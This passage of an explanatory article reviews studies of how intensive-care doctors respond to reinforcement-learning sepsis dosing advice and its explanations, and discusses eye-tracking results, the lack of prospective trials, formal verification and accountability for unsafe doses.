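Explanations could help doctors catch such errors, but experiments so far offer little evidence that they do. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe for 16 patients each on a computer. Depending on the case, doctors saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or the same recommendation with a list of the most important patient features. Compared with no advice, the AI recommendation shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without the feature list and 85 with it. The vasopressor shift was 0.05 with or without the list.

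Doctors' reports of how useful the explanations were did not predict whether they followed the advice. Some said the listed features made no physiological sense. The policy may be faulty, or the features may reflect a real pattern that doctors haven't noticed before.

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* had found a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. Its 24 clinicians treated four patients for whom a rebuilt AI Clinician disagreed with usual practice. A chart of important features made the advice seem more useful and raised their confidence. Yet they chose the recommended combination about 42 per cent of the time with or without an explanation, not far above the 33 per cent without any advice.

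Half of the 24 clinicians "negotiated", for example by accepting the advice on fluid but not on vasopressors, or by giving fluid first and waiting to see whether the patient still needed a vasopressor. Seven ignored the advice in every case. Eleven wanted information that the program lacked, such as an ultrasound scan or the patient's response to having their legs raised.

The 2025 simulation displayed four explanations at once: the features that mattered most, the predicted change in mortality, the advantage over other doses, and the most influential past patients. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, report where 19 of the doctors looked. The doctors looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) against 704 for safe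 advice. Nearly all the increase was on the recommendation. Each explanation drew about 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, but the study was too small to confirm or rule out a difference. The doctors also didn't look back at the chart or monitor significantly more after unsafe advice, so there is little sign that they investigated why it was wrong.

### Imperfect advice in difficult cases

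Doctors need the most help when the guidelines give no clear answer. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) found that clinicians disliked AI involvement in routine decisions, such as whether to treat low blood pressure, but were more open to it in decisions such as how much fluid to give.

The advice may also be worst in difficult cases. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a model that finds the 100 most similar past situations and recommends the treatment with the lowest mortality among them. On 6,928 held-out patients, the model's policy scored 2.97 points above the clinicians' policy under weighted importance sampling. Among patients with abnormal readings in many organ systems, it scored 2.98 points below the clinicians'. That deficit could be due to chance, but the drop relative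 to other patients was statistically significant. Given the estimator's weaknesses described earlier, these scores are only weak evidence about what the treatments do.

The team then gave six difficult cases to 228 American critical-care physicians, who each decided on four to six of them. Five experts had rated every treatment option beforehand without seeing the AI's advice, and a decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient. Each physician received one of three forms of advice and decided one case without advice.

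| Advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three forms of advice differed significantly from no advice. But physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by following it. When the advice was poor, they often chose a treatment one step away from it, and those choices were usually better than more distant ones. Sivaraman and colleagues think disagreement with the program made physicians reconsider the case and then adapt the advice.

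This is more encouraging than the older view that doctors either obey or ignore a program. But physicians also chose the exact treatment recommended 26.8 per cent of the time after seeing the advice, compared with 8.0 per cent without it, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. Warnings could also mislead them. When the list of treatments to avoid included a good one, the share of physicians who chose a treatment on that list fell from 15.5 to 4.1 per cent. As in the simulated ward, "good" and "poor" reflect expert opinion, not patient outcomes.

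### A better dose or a dangerous one

A policy that always agrees with doctors can't improve on their practice, so any benefit has to come from recommendations they would not have made. Those recommendations also include its most harmful mistakes. Festor and colleagues call this a "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which the policy's advice is better on average but occasionally bad, and the clinician can't tell from the screen whether a given recommendation is good or bad.

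Suppose a policy makes 100 recommendations that differ sharply from usual practice, of which 70 would help the patient and 30 would do harm. If doctors stop 83 per cent of both kinds, they prevent about 25 harmful doses but also block about 58 beneficial ones. To do better, they have to tell the beneficial unusual doses from the harmful ones. The 2025 simulation didn't test whether they can, because it included no correct recommendations that looked wrong.

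Gross's verified average survival probability of 0.8751 gives a doctor almost no information about the recommended dose. Storm can also compute the probability of survival from the patient's current state under the recommended dose and under the usual one. That comparison is closer to what the doctor needs, but it is subject to all the model's errors. It is also similar to the advantage over other doses that the simulation already displayed.

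Proof that a policy never recommends a high vasopressor dose at high blood pressure seems useful because it gives the doctor one less mistake to watch for. However, the proof holds only within the model, and a doctor who hears that a system is "formally verified" may check its advice less carefully.

Verification also assumes that doctors give the doses the policy recommends. If they give the recommended fluid but not the vasopressor, they are following a different policy that nobody has verified. An auditor could estimate how often doctors accept, adapt or reject each type of recommendation, and build the Markov chain from the resulting treatments.

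A feature ranking is a poor guide to whether an unusual dose is safe. Recent fluid ranked first for Gross's policy, which many doctors would find reassuring, but a policy that only repeats the last dose could produce the same ranking.

None of these experiments showed clinicians a verified property, and no published study appears to have done so. A test could use simulated patients whose responses the researchers know, with some unusual doses that help and others that harm. Clinicians would see these doses with and without a verified guarantee or a feature ranking, and the researchers would measure how well the clinicians distinguished the helpful doses from the harmful ones.

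### How far testing has come

When the AI Clinician appeared in 2018, Imperial BRC (2018), the research centre that backed it, announced that the next step was to try it in British hospitals with real-time data. Plans for two studies followed. The first, Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, was to run the software in four intensive-care units to test whether it worked reliably in real time. Because the study was observational, it could test the data connections and collect doctors' opinions of the advice, but it could not show whether following the advice helps patients.

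The second study, *AI Clinician XP2*, was also observational and was due to enroll 64 participants and finish in June 2023. Its registry status is "unknown", meaning the planned end date has passed and nobody has confirmed the study's progress for at least two years. Decentrialz's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* lists the same status for the first study, so the entries don't show whether either was completed.

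Testing of other learned policies is no more advanced. In their May 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues named the lack of prospective randomised trials of "AI clinicians" as a major barrier to their use. OVISS, a prominent 2025 study, used reinforcement learning to decide when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor. Sivaraman and colleagues list it among the models evaluated only on past records, without clinicians.

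Good results on past records don't guarantee a benefit. Festor and colleagues cite an alert system for kidney injury that performed well retrospectively but made outcomes worse in use. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025) describes a circular problem for developers, in which a hospital may want some sign of clinical benefit before it tests a system on patients, but early research rarely has such data.

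A decisive trial would also need about 4,200 patients per group to detect a fall in mortality from 22.5 to 20 per cent with the usual 80 per cent power. If doctors followed the advice only often enough to achieve half of that benefit, the trial would need about 17,000 per group.

### Who is accountable for the dose

Habli and colleagues argue that a doctor who follows a bad recommendation may not be fully accountable if the patient dies, even though the doctor made the final decision. They consider moral accountability, not legal liability. On a common philosophical view, people are accountable for an action if they had control over it and understood it well enough, or if their lack of control or understanding was their own fault. A doctor controls whether to give the dose, but not how the program interprets the patient's data, and usually can't find out how it reached its advice.

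Hospital records don't capture the fluid a patient loses through sweat and breath. A program that relies on those records may recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much already. A doctor at the bedside can catch this mistake, but may miss one that depends on a calculation nobody can see.

Habli and colleagues conclude that keeping the doctor in charge creates a dilemma. The program adds little if doctors work out their own answer every time, but if they accept its advice without doing so, they have even less control and understanding. The 2026 experiment suggests a middle course, since physicians can use the advice as a reason to reconsider their own decision. Nguyen and colleagues similarly recommend that doctors assess the patient before looking at the advice and practise on deliberately wrong recommendations.

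The doctors in the eye-tracking study spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each case. At that rate, reviewing a recommendation every four hours would take about 32 minutes per patient per day, or more than five hours for ten patients, although doctors would do some of that work anyway. A hospital that gives its staff less time is partly responsible for any unsafe recommendations they miss.

Habli and colleagues would extend accountability to the developers and to the engineers who declare the system safe, though they think none of them fully meets the traditional conditions for it either. Developers can't foresee every clinical situation, and people writing a safety case before the program is used can't predict how doctors will change their behaviour in response to it. They therefore want the safety case updated with evidence from use.

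Verification strengthens the argument for holding developers accountable. It lets them compute how often a policy leaves low blood pressure untreated, which a doctor with a few minutes at the bedside can't do. Ignorance excuses people only if it isn't due to negligence, so developers who can run this calculation have little excuse for not knowing the result.
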